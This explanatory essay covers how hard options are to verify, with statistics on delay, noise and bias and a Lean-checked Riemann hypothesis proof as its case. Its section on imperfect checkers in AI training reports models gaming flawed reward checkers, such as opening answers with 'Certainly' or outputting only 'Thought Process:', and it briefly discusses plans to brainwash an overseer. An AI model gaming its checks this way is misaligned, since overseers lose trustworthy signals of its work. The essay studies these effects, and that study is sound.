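# Checking Whether an Option Is Good: Fields with Fast, Cheap Checks and Fields Where Outcomes Come Late

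## What it takes to confirm that an unfamiliar option is good

Verification means finding out whether a proposed solution, product or decision is good. Its difficulty varies greatly between fields. A computer can check a suitably written mathematical proof within hours, while the effects of a change to a pension system emerge over decades. This difference matters for AI safety because AI systems now propose proofs, programs and plans that the people responsible for them could not have produced. The *overseer* is the person or body that has to decide which of these to accept. An *option* is anything proposed for acceptance, and a *check* is a procedure that returns evidence on whether an option is good.

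### Two proposals on one day

Suppose a national academy of sciences, which judges research and advises its government, receives two proposals on 20 November 2026. The first is an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge actually released this proof that day, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The second proposal, invented for comparison, is a bill that raises the retirement age by two years and moves younger workers out of the state pension into individual savings accounts.

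The academy can know a great deal about the proof by evening. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the checks. The whole library had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC. Lean's kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects each step, had accepted all 175,187 modules by about 18:17. A separately written checker accepted the full proof at 19:05 after 28 minutes of computing, and another did at 21:19 after a little over three minutes. Two checks were still running at 22:05. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which even an academy with no number theorists could have relied on.

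The academy knows much less about the bill. Its staff can check the text for contradictory clauses, redo the arithmetic in the cost projection, and ask economists whether the assumptions look sensible. But the academy wants to know whether people who retire in 2060 will have enough to live on, and nothing anyone does on 20 November can settle that. By the time the outcome is known, forty years of wages, interest rates and later governments will have affected it too.

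### Five measures of a check

Five measures describe what a check can do for an overseer.

- Delay is the time from proposing an option to having the result of the check. For the Riemann proof it was about a day. For the bill it is close to forty years, if the question is income in old age.
- Cost is the money, labour and risk that one check takes. Sutherland estimates that anyone who wants to repeat the main comparison needs roughly 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk. Testing the bill by enacting it puts the retirement of millions of people at risk. Cost can also vary within a single problem. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) gives the case of a logic puzzle in which somebody asserts that the Dane owns the dog: one clue may be enough to refute the claim, or the solver may have to combine several.
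- Error is how often a check passes bad options or fails good ones. Even Lean's checkers do some of each. One of them hit its default step limit on five modules of the Riemann proof, and passed them only after a rerun with a higher limit. As for passing bad options, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports a short spike of bugs found during 2026 in the kernel and in other checkers. Lean's developers already recommended running several checkers, in the hope that a bug in one would be absent from the others. The spike prompted work on checkers that are themselves proved correct.
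- Repeatability is how many times an overseer can check the same option, or one like it, under comparable conditions. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library and got the same proof file. No country can live through the years to 2060 twice, once with the reform and once without.
- Coverage is the share of what the overseer cares about that the check actually tests. Lean's verdict covers the truth of the theorem. It does not explain the ideas in the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look to mathematicians to do that later. In software the gap can be more serious. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, counts it cheap to verify that code passes a specific test and costly to verify that it fulfils its specification.

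### Inspection, argument and outcome

An overseer can accept an option on the basis of inspection, argument or outcome. Inspection means examining the option itself, as when a teacher checks a completed sudoku. Argument means weighing the reasons someone gives for the option, such as the cost projection attached to a bill. Outcome means seeing what happens when someone tries the option, whether in a trial or in actual use.

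A formal proof can be confirmed by inspection alone. The file contains everything that makes the proof valid, and the rules of validity were set beforehand, so a program can do the entire inspection. The text of the pension bill, by contrast, is only one cause of the outcome the academy cares about, so even a perfect reading of it leaves the main question open. Cunningham draws a similar line between internal properties, where human judgment is the final authority, and external ones, which depend on facts about the world. Whether a joke is funny is internal and easy to verify, while whether a treatment works is external and hard to verify. Formal proofs fit this division a little awkwardly, since human judgment doesn't settle whether a step follows, but like jokes, they can be checked without waiting for anything to happen.

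People rely heavily on familiarity when they judge an option by inspection. A doctor who glances at a patient and suspects an infection is drawing on many earlier patients whose illnesses ran their course. Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and on how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities. A person judging a truly unfamiliar option has not had that opportunity. A pensions expert who has seen twenty changes to a retirement age, but none combined with a particular kind of savings account, may still feel about as confident as usual when judging that combination.

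Arguments for a new option are weaker for a related reason: their premises have to come from experience with old options. The projection for the bill might assume that workers will save much as they did under some earlier scheme, but the academy does not know whether that experience applies to the new one.

Overseers may also be losing some of the signs they used to recognise a careful argument by. In a simple model of Cunningham's, a reader sees only a signal s, the sum of a document's quality q and its polish p. As long as better documents also tend to be more polished, s is a reliable guide to q. Once language models make polish easy for everybody, Cunningham expects readers to fall back on the author's reputation. Cunningham calls the model "hasty", and it needs an extra assumption, because if every document ended up equally polished, ranking by s would still rank by q. The worry holds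 if readers see s imperfectly, or if some weak documents end up more polished than strong ones.

Novelty is much less of an obstacle where a machine can check the result. Lean's kernel could check the Riemann proof even though the proof contained new ideas. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, treats novelty and verifiability as separate dimensions. Let E be the size of a task, n its novelty and v the degree to which a machine can check the output. A new algorithm that comes with a test suite then takes human effort of about n(1 − av)E, where a is the rate at which the AI system corrects itself against the tests. Frontier research or product strategy takes about (n + c)E, where c represents the effort of human checking, because people have to both specify what they want and verify the output. Even with perfect checking, people would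 still have to specify what they want, because being able to recognise a correct output does not produce one.

The overseer's ability to check matters most of all for *approval-directed AI*, which picks the action its overseer would rate highest on reflection. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed the idea in the 2010s. Such a system has no separate goal that could make up for the overseer's mistakes, so it passes over good actions that the overseer cannot recognise as good and takes bad ones that look good on reflection. The attraction, as Steven Byrnes (2026) explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, is that a plan to brainwash the overseer into approving will generally score badly if the overseer as they are now evaluates it. Byrnes also describes two difficulties, which he takes from the researcher Abram Demski. The first is that a capable system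 would probably have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so a learned imitation of the overseer would have to do the rating, and it may rate plans differently from the real overseer. The second is that the imitation is limited by what the overseer knows. If the system considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", Byrnes's mock-technical example, an overseer who has no idea what the words mean has no basis for a rating.

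### What makes a task easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties of an easily checked task in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025). Wei wanted to predict which tasks AI would master, but the list is just as useful to an overseer judging a single option. It partly overlaps with the five measures.

| Wei's property | Nearest measure | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
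| Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are | None | A precondition for the measures of error and coverage: without a standard nobody can say that a check went wrong |
| Fast to verify: a few seconds per solution | Delay | Wei sets a far stricter limit than an overseer usually needs |
| Scalable to verify: many solutions at the same time | Cost, partly repeatability | Wei has many different solutions in mind, while repeatability includes checking one option again |
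| Low noise: the result tracks the quality of the solution closely | Error and coverage | Includes every gap between result and quality, random or not |
| Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions | None | Matters more for improving an option than for accepting or refusing it |

Wei's list does not include repeatability as a separate item. Karpathy's shorter list in *Verifiability* begins with it. The setting must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each attempt. Wei may have left out resetting because most of the examples in the essay are puzzles and programs, which take almost no effort to restart. Of the conditions a pension system fails to meet, resettability is the most obvious.

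In Wei's extreme example, anyone can propose the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli" in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. A sudoku, by contrast, is slow to solve and trivial to check. Researchers disagree about which pattern is more typical. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, marking a competition problem takes no effort, and a thorough set of test cases lets a reviewer check code without reading it. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but an obscure name still needs looking up. The diet can't have even a partial answer key until some people have eaten it for a long time.

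### Five ways of being hard to check

"Hard to check" covers several conditions, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some checks are hard only because they take a lot of work. Wei points out that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, but an editor who hires enough fact-checkers will still have the answer by the deadline.

Hiring more researchers does not speed up the check when the effect itself is slow. Finding out what eating bison and broccoli does to the heart over twenty years takes twenty years, however many people work on it. Researchers can only start sooner, or measure an earlier sign of the result and accept the risk that it predicts the result poorly.

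Even a result that arrives on time can be confounded, meaning mixed with the effects of other causes. People who take up the diet may take up running in the same month. If they end up healthier, the running may be the cause, and observing another thousand people who started both won't show which one helped. The overseer needs a different comparison, such as one between people assigned at random to follow the diet or not.

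A pension reform is harder to check than a diet, because many people can try a diet but a country adopts a particular reform once, in circumstances that will not return. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called a class of planning problems with this and other features "wicked problems". According to a summary of their argument by Psych Safety, a website on safety and teamwork, each such problem is essentially unique, and every attempt counts and cannot be undone. A good result from a single attempt may owe as much to luck as to the plan, and the overseer cannot try again to find out.

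Finally, people may lack an agreed standard. *Benchmarking Real Work* separates this condition, in which the goal itself is unclear, from those that make it hard to tell whether a clear goal was met. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI systems, offers a rough test for an unclear goal. Two experts each write a checking program from the task description. If the goal is clear, any solution that passes one program will pass the other. "Make this game more fun" fails this test, and the guide tells readers to reject such tasks.

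*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) observes that a checking program can accept every right answer to a question that has many, provided that the question itself determines which answers are acceptable. Checking becomes difficult when that depends on who is judging. Two members of the academy could agree on every forecast about the pension bill and still disagree about whether it is good, because one cares most about the poorest pensioners and the other about the burden on young workers. No amount of money or waiting would settle their disagreement. The academy could fix a standard in advance, such as the share of pensioners in poverty in 2060, and measure that, but the check would not cover the burden on young workers.

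## How delay, noise and repetition limit what checking can show

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as good, a check can be too slow, too noisy or too biased to settle whether an option meets the standard. We can use simple arithmetic to estimate roughly how much each problem limits what a check can show.

### Delay

Suppose an engineering team plans ten successive improvements to a machine and must see the result of each before designing the next. The ten checks take ten minutes in total if each takes one minute, and fifty years if each takes five years.

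Faster thinking does little to shorten a programme whose checks are slow. If the team needs a year to design each improvement, the slow programme takes sixty years, and an AI system that designs each one in a second cuts that to fifty. With the one-minute check, the same AI system cuts the programme from ten years to ten minutes. Wei says progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there.

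Parallel checks save a great deal of time when the overseer can list the options in advance. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies a doctor who chooses between two treatments for each of T patients and sees results only at the end of each batch. It measures regret, the total benefit lost because some patients got the worse treatment. If the doctor sees each patient's result before treating the next, the worst-case regret grows like √T. With M batches, the paper's best policy has a worst-case regret of about T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))). For 10,000 patients, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is 464 with two batches, 193 with three and 136 with four, compared with 100 for one patient at a time. If each outcome takes a year to appear, four batches take four years, while treating one patient at a time takes 10,000 years.

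The ten improvements are harder to run in parallel because the team uses each result to design the next one. If the team could list two candidates for every step beforehand, it could build a machine for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations and have every result in five years. With ten candidates per step, it would need ten billion machines.

Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, proved a more general limit, close to an earlier result by Arkadi Nemirovski. A searcher tries to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function with n adjustable settings, and may test a very large number of points in every round. In the worst case, if the number of rounds r is well below the cube root of n, the remaining error is still about 1/(2√(r + 1)) in suitable units, the same rate as with one test per round. The proof uses a function whose settings are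 grouped into hidden blocks, so that tests in early rounds reveal almost nothing about later blocks. Reducing the error from 1/4 to 1/8 then requires fifteen rounds instead of three. With the slow check, at five years per round, that means seventy-five years instead of fifteen. Outside this worst case, parallel tests do help when the function is a sum of separate parts or has few settings.

An overseer can also start new trials while old ones are still running. Someone who makes one choice a month and waits five years for each result makes sixty choices before learning anything. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that delay adds to the loss if the merits of the options stay the same on average, but multiplies the loss if an adversary can change them. The added loss does not keep growing with the number of choices in the stable case, according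 to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025). It does keep growing in the adversarial case, because the results are always out of date when they arrive.

### Noise

A late result may also be too noisy to use. Suppose a school tries a new teaching method on one group of pupils and compares their average exam mark with a second group's. The standardized effect d is the true difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of individual marks. If marks have a standard deviation of 10, a true difference of 5 marks gives d = 0.5.

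The usual convention is to ask for a test at the 5% level with 80% power. The 5% level means that a method with no effect gives a significant difference, in one direction or the other, only one time in twenty. The 80% power means that a real effect of size d gives a significant result four times in five. With n pupils in each group, chance moves the difference between the averages by about √(2/n) standard deviations. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 times that amount to be significant, and the true difference has to lie another 0.84 times that amount higher for the test to succeed 80% of the time. So d = 2.80 × √(2/n), which gives

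n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7/d² per group.

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, suggested rounding the 15.7 in the sample-size formula up to 16 so that statisticians could remember it in meetings. Because halving the effect quadruples the number of pupils needed, the school needs about 63 pupils per group to detect a gain of 5 marks, 393 for 2 marks, and 1,570 for 1 mark.

Confirming gradual improvement therefore takes many participants. Ten changes worth d = 0.1 each may add up to d = 1, and a test of all ten together needs about 32 people, 16 per group. Testing them one at a time takes 3,140 people for each change and 31,400 in all. The combined test needs far fewer people, but it doesn't show which changes helped. Small effects are also common where good methods already exist. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*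 (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) puts typical effects at 0.7 to 1.0 when researchers compare training with no training, and often at 0.1 to 0.3 when they compare two active methods.

Estimating an effect's size precisely also takes more people than detecting the effect. By the same guide's formulas, a study needs 63 people per group to detect an effect of d = 0.5, but 193 per group to estimate it to within 0.2 either way.

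The formulas assume that observations are independent. Pupils in one class share a teacher, so their marks tend to be correlated. If each class has m pupils and the correlation between classmates' marks is ρ, the school needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many pupils. For classes of 20 and a correlation of only 0.05, that factor is 1.95. The same problem arises when an overseer asks several AI systems to judge an option. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of checking errors, cites a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, provide about as much information as two independent votes. The formula gives that result at a correlation of about 0.44.

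### What a pass is worth

The chance that an option that passes a check is good depends on the check and on the base rate, the share of good options among all those proposed. Suppose 1% of options are good, as might happen in a laboratory that screens many molecules for a few that work, and the check passes 80% of good options and 5% of bad ones.

Out of 10,000 options, 100 are good and 80 of those pass. Of the 9,900 bad ones, 495 pass. The overseer therefore sees 575 passes, of which 80 are good, or about 14%. In general, with base rate g, true-pass rate t and false-pass rate f,

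P(good | pass) = gt / (gt + (1 − g)f).

Odds are often easier to work with. The odds that an option is good start at 1 to 99, and a pass multiplies them by t/f, here 16, to give 16 to 99, the same 14%. Passing a second independent check with the same rates multiplies them by 16 again, to 256 to 99, or about 72%. Passing a third raises the probability to almost 98%. But each check also rejects a fifth of the good options that reach it, so only 64 of the original 100 pass two checks and 51 pass three.

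The rise to 72% depends heavily on the two checks being independent. Suppose half of the 495 false passes come from a blind spot that both checks share, so those options always pass again, while the rest pass again 5% of the time. About 260 bad options then remain alongside the 64 good ones, and an option that passed twice has only a 20% chance of being good.

A pass is also weaker evidence when the study is small, because a small study lowers t. If the check catches only 20% of good options and still passes 5% of bad ones, an option that passes has a 4% chance of being good instead of 14%. Naqvi and colleagues add that small studies that find a real effect tend to exaggerate its size. Testing many options also makes a pass weaker evidence. Someone who submits twenty worthless options to a check with a 5% false-pass rate has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

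### Bias

Noise shrinks as observations accumulate, but bias does not. Suppose researchers compare the average health score of n people on the bison-and-broccoli diet with the known average for the population, and the running that many dieters took up adds b to their average. If σ is the standard deviation of individual scores, the typical size of the error, the root-mean-square error, is

√(b² + σ²/n).

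With σ = 1 and b = 0.1, the error is 0.141 for 100 dieters and 0.1005 for 10,000, and it never falls below 0.1. An unbiased study of 100 people has an error of 0.1, so a study of a million people with this bias is no more accurate.

In a test that compares two groups, extra data can make matters worse. The table shows the chance that a worthless option comes out significantly better than the alternative in the test described above.

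| People per group | No bias | Bias of 0.1 standard deviations in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 393 | 2.5% | 29% |
| 1,570 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | over 99% |

The 80% in the third row is the power of that test to detect d = 0.1. The test cannot distinguish a real benefit of that size from a bias of that size.

Official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations in the United States gave a rare chance to measure such a bias in surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with those counts. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A panel with about 1,000 responses per wave, which recruited people by post and lent tablets to those without internet access, was off by about 4 points. When answers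 to a yes-or-no question are split about evenly, σ is about 0.5, so a bias of 0.17 makes even an enormous survey only about as accurate as a random sample of (0.5/0.17)² ≈ 9 people. Bradley and colleagues likewise estimate that the Facebook survey was equivalent to a random sample of fewer than ten people in April. They trace part of the error to the survey's weighting, which did not correct for education or race.

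If the researchers cannot randomly assign people to the diet, they can measure running and adjust for it, but this accounts only for the causes they thought to measure.

### A single trial

With one observation, even the noise is unknown. Statisticians estimate variance from how far observations lie from their average, using

s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1).

When there is only one trial (n = 1), the single observation equals the average, so the formula for sample variance gives zero divided by zero. The root-mean-square error is √(b² + σ²), where b is the bias and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and one trial is not enough to estimate either. Many decisions in strategy and institutional design provide only one observation.

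A pension reform affects millions of people, but their outcomes are not independent, because they all live through the same interest rates and governments, much as pupils in a class share a teacher. By the formula for classes, m people whose outcomes have correlation ρ provide as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent people, which never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.05, a whole country of pensioners provides no more information than 20 independent people. Estimating ρ requires a comparison between countries, so data from a single country are not enough.

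The overseer can estimate σ from similar reforms elsewhere, if there are any. Setting n = 1 in the sample-size formula then gives d ≈ 4, so one country with the reform would have to differ from one without it by four standard deviations for the test to have 80% power. A disaster might produce a difference that large, but a modest benefit would not.

### Imperfect checkers in AI training

An AI system trained on *verifiable rewards* learns from the signals of a checker, a program that checks its output. Training repeats the check thousands of times, which makes it a good setting for seeing which errors average out. In a common method, the model writes several answers to a question, the checker passes or fails each one, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of what happens when the checker makes mistakes. They conclude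 that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it occurs.

When a check's errors are random, meaning that their rate depends only on whether an answer is right, right answers receive more reward on average than wrong ones. The difference is J, the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate. The check with 80% true passes and 5% false passes has J = 0.75, which is a good training signal, even though an overseer who accepted one option that passed would usually get a bad one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a mathematical model of training in which learning speed is proportional to J, so training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker. In this model, the AI learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative.

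Their experiments with a small model on Python problems fit this fairly well. The model solved 12.8% of problems before training, and the same number of training steps brought it to these levels:

| J | Errors in the checker | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% false passes, 10% false rejections | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% false rejections | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% false passes | 14.6% |
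| 0.0 | 50% of each | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% false passes, 50% false rejections | 0.16% |

The two rows at J = 0.3 suggest that false passes do more harm than false rejections. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

Even when errors are random, their pattern matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) sometimes reversed the checker's verdicts on every answer to a question. With 20% of questions reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training without reversals, though given the uncertainty the loss could be nearly three points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. In a comparison with few runs, reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual answers lowered the score more than reversing 10% of whole questions. Reversing a whole question rewards wrong answers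 and penalizes right ones, but at a 10% rate this is outweighed by the nine in ten questions that are still judged correctly.

J does not fully explain how noise affects training. Gupta and Joshi report that one Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. Random rewards, where J is zero, raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. That gain did not carry over to other model families, and the model may have seen the test questions before. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so conclusions about how much noise training tolerates may not apply widely.

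A checker's systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer, which a model can learn to produce. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums with decimals and built deliberate faults into the checker. When the checker passed every answer containing the word "Certainly", one model learned to open with that word, and its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct checker. When the checker passed answers containing "python" instead, the model began to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict the damage. A checker that accepted answers a little too high or too low did less harm than one that accepted errors in only one direction, even though the first made more mistakes at the start.

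False rejections were milder. Faced with a checker that rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and went on improving.

Collapse also happens without deliberate sabotage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model acting as the checker tended to approve answers that began like reasoning. After training, 94% of the answers were just the words "Thought Process:". But some systematic errors do not become more common with training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that let some faulty programs through, and found that training did not increase the share of false passes on average. Close to half of the reward given in error still went to programs with real bugs.

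Occasionally using a correct checker helps somewhat. Egashira and colleagues found that one correct check every ten steps mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off. The collapsing runs needed one every two steps, and in most cases the models kept producing the rewarded feature alongside correct work.

A checker's error rate measured on one system may also not hold for a stronger one. In another study from the Gupta and Joshi review, a checker that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones, so its false-pass rate rose from 32% to 83%. If it passed 80% of right answers from both groups, a pass would be weak evidence that a weaker model's answer was right, but slight evidence that a stronger model's answer was wrong.

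## Mathematics: proofs checked by computer

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check it. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking a proof this way by hand is possible in theory but takes far too many steps.

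### How the check works

Anyone who wants a theorem checked has to supply a statement and a proof. Here is a complete example in Lean, which says that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold:

```
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two propositions, p and q, and an assumed proof h of "p and q". The goal, "q and p", follows the last colon. The second line is the *proof term*, an expression that builds a proof of the goal from h. In Lean a proof of "p and q" is a pair, so `h.right` is a proof of q and `h.left` is a proof of p. `And.intro` takes proofs of two propositions and returns a proof of both, in that order.

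The kernel works out what the term proves and compares the result with the statement. Here the term proves "q and p", which matches, so the kernel accepts it. If the author had written `And.intro h.left h.right`, without swapping the two halves, the term would prove "p and q", and the kernel would reject it.

People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They use tactics, which are commands that search for a term, or ask an AI system for one. These tools don't need to be simple or reliable, because the kernel checks whatever term they produce.

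The last step is to list the axioms, the assumptions that the proof uses without proving them. The command `#print axioms and_flip` shows that this proof uses none. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses up to three standard axioms, one of which lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection. The list matters because anyone can declare a new axiom in Lean, and a contradictory one makes every statement provable. The list also reveals whether an author has written `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which Lean compiles with a warning.

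The kernel applies the same rules to every step, so an idea that would take a human referee a month to check takes the kernel no longer than a familiar one. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one of the newer checkers checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

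Longer proofs do need more memory to check. Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the blog *Xena* to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blogger reports that their own machine quickly ran out of memory and that the proof compiled only on a borrowed one with 96 cores and 500 GB. Even a short line can take a long time to check if it requires the kernel to carry out a large calculation. Such calculations caused the timeouts on five modules of the Riemann proof.

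### What the overseer still has to read

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to judge whether that statement matches what they meant.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena shows how easily a formal version can go wrong, with an example much like this one:

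```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers ℕ include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but no proof of it will compile, so someone will probably notice the mistake.

A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author excludes zero and also adds the harmless condition that x is smaller than z, but mistypes it as z < x. Then xⁿ alone is larger than zⁿ, so xⁿ + yⁿ can never equal zⁿ, and a proof takes a few lines. The kernel would accept that proof even if the theorem were named after Fermat.

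A mathematician who knows Lean can usually catch such a slip easily if the statement is short, but some statements are long. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, rested on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib did not yet contain. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

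Xena considers the proof itself the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If someone had defined one of the groups on the list wrongly, the real group would probably be missing, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But a proof rules out only some errors. If the theorem merely says that every finite simple group is on the list, a definition that lets in too many groups makes the theorem easier to prove.

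Lean code can also mislead an overseer when it contains no errors. OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean files. Xena looked at 290 theorems with Lean code and found about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file instead proves a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the file settled the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

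### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an unusually hard test of this way of checking, because there was nothing else to check. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, announced it in a four-page note. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper. Reading the proof's 17 million lines at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

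Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes a minute to read. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even integers are excluded because they are known zeros that the hypothesis doesn't cover. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one that should not count.

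That still leaves the definition of the zeta function to check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work behind the definition, which included a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. The definition was in place well over a year before Alpöge's announcement, and mathematicians had already used the surrounding theory to prove a theorem they knew to be true, which is good evidence that the definition is correct.

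The Lean and Mathlib communities based their certification of 21 November on four findings: the statement is correct, the library compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid. The third finding was needed because the name `RiemannHypothesis` could have come to mean something else somewhere in 17 million lines. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves what that file states. In Sutherland's log, the statements and everything they depend on come to 51,692 declarations, compared with about 1.47 million for the whole proof, so less than 4% of the declarations can affect what the theorems mean. For the fourth finding, the communities ran the checkers on an exported data file that malicious code in the original sources could not reach.

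Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check on the university's servers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) explains why the five main theorems are stated correctly. They cover the original hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, a family related to the zeta function. By 21 November the compile and the kernel run had succeeded, as they had for Sutherland. The axiom list contained only the three standard axioms, and nanoda, an independently written checker, had accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

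Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose AI found the proof. The verdicts come from the checkers, which anyone can rerun on the same files, so this connection is less of a problem than it may seem.

Two checkers bundled with a recent version of Lean could not check the original proof because it contained a type of definition they did not support. A newer version of one of them accepted it.

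On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. The statements were identical to the originals, so nobody had to vet them again. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the compact edition the next day, after a five-hour run.

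### Human referees and written proofs

Journals still rely on referees to check most proofs, but a very long proof can be difficult for referees to check fully. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, proposed in 1611, that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. The proof consisted of some 300 pages and a large body of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were "99% certain" it was correct but could not certify all of the calculations.

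Hales responded by organising a project to produce a formal proof, which finished in 2014. He estimates that it took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. The referees had been right about the theorem, but removing the remaining doubt took sixteen years from the announcement. AI has since made translating proofs into formal form much faster. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days.

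Experts still have to read the proofs that AI systems write in ordinary mathematical prose, and reading them is slow. One of OpenAI's October papers describes a way to multiply large whole numbers faster than most experts had thought possible. Two weeks after the release, David Harvey, who helped discover the previous fastest method, called the result "plausible" and said that most of the details were still unchecked (*On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, 2026). He had discussed the new algorithms extensively with an AI system to understand them.

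Xena reports that three papers in OpenAI's release have since been retracted because of a sign error. None came with Lean code. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean's kernel would normally reject any step that depends on one.

Even careful experts take many results on trust. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he starts by assuming a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise. But he gave up on fully understanding several celebrated proofs, and relied on their authors and on other people who had hopefully read them.

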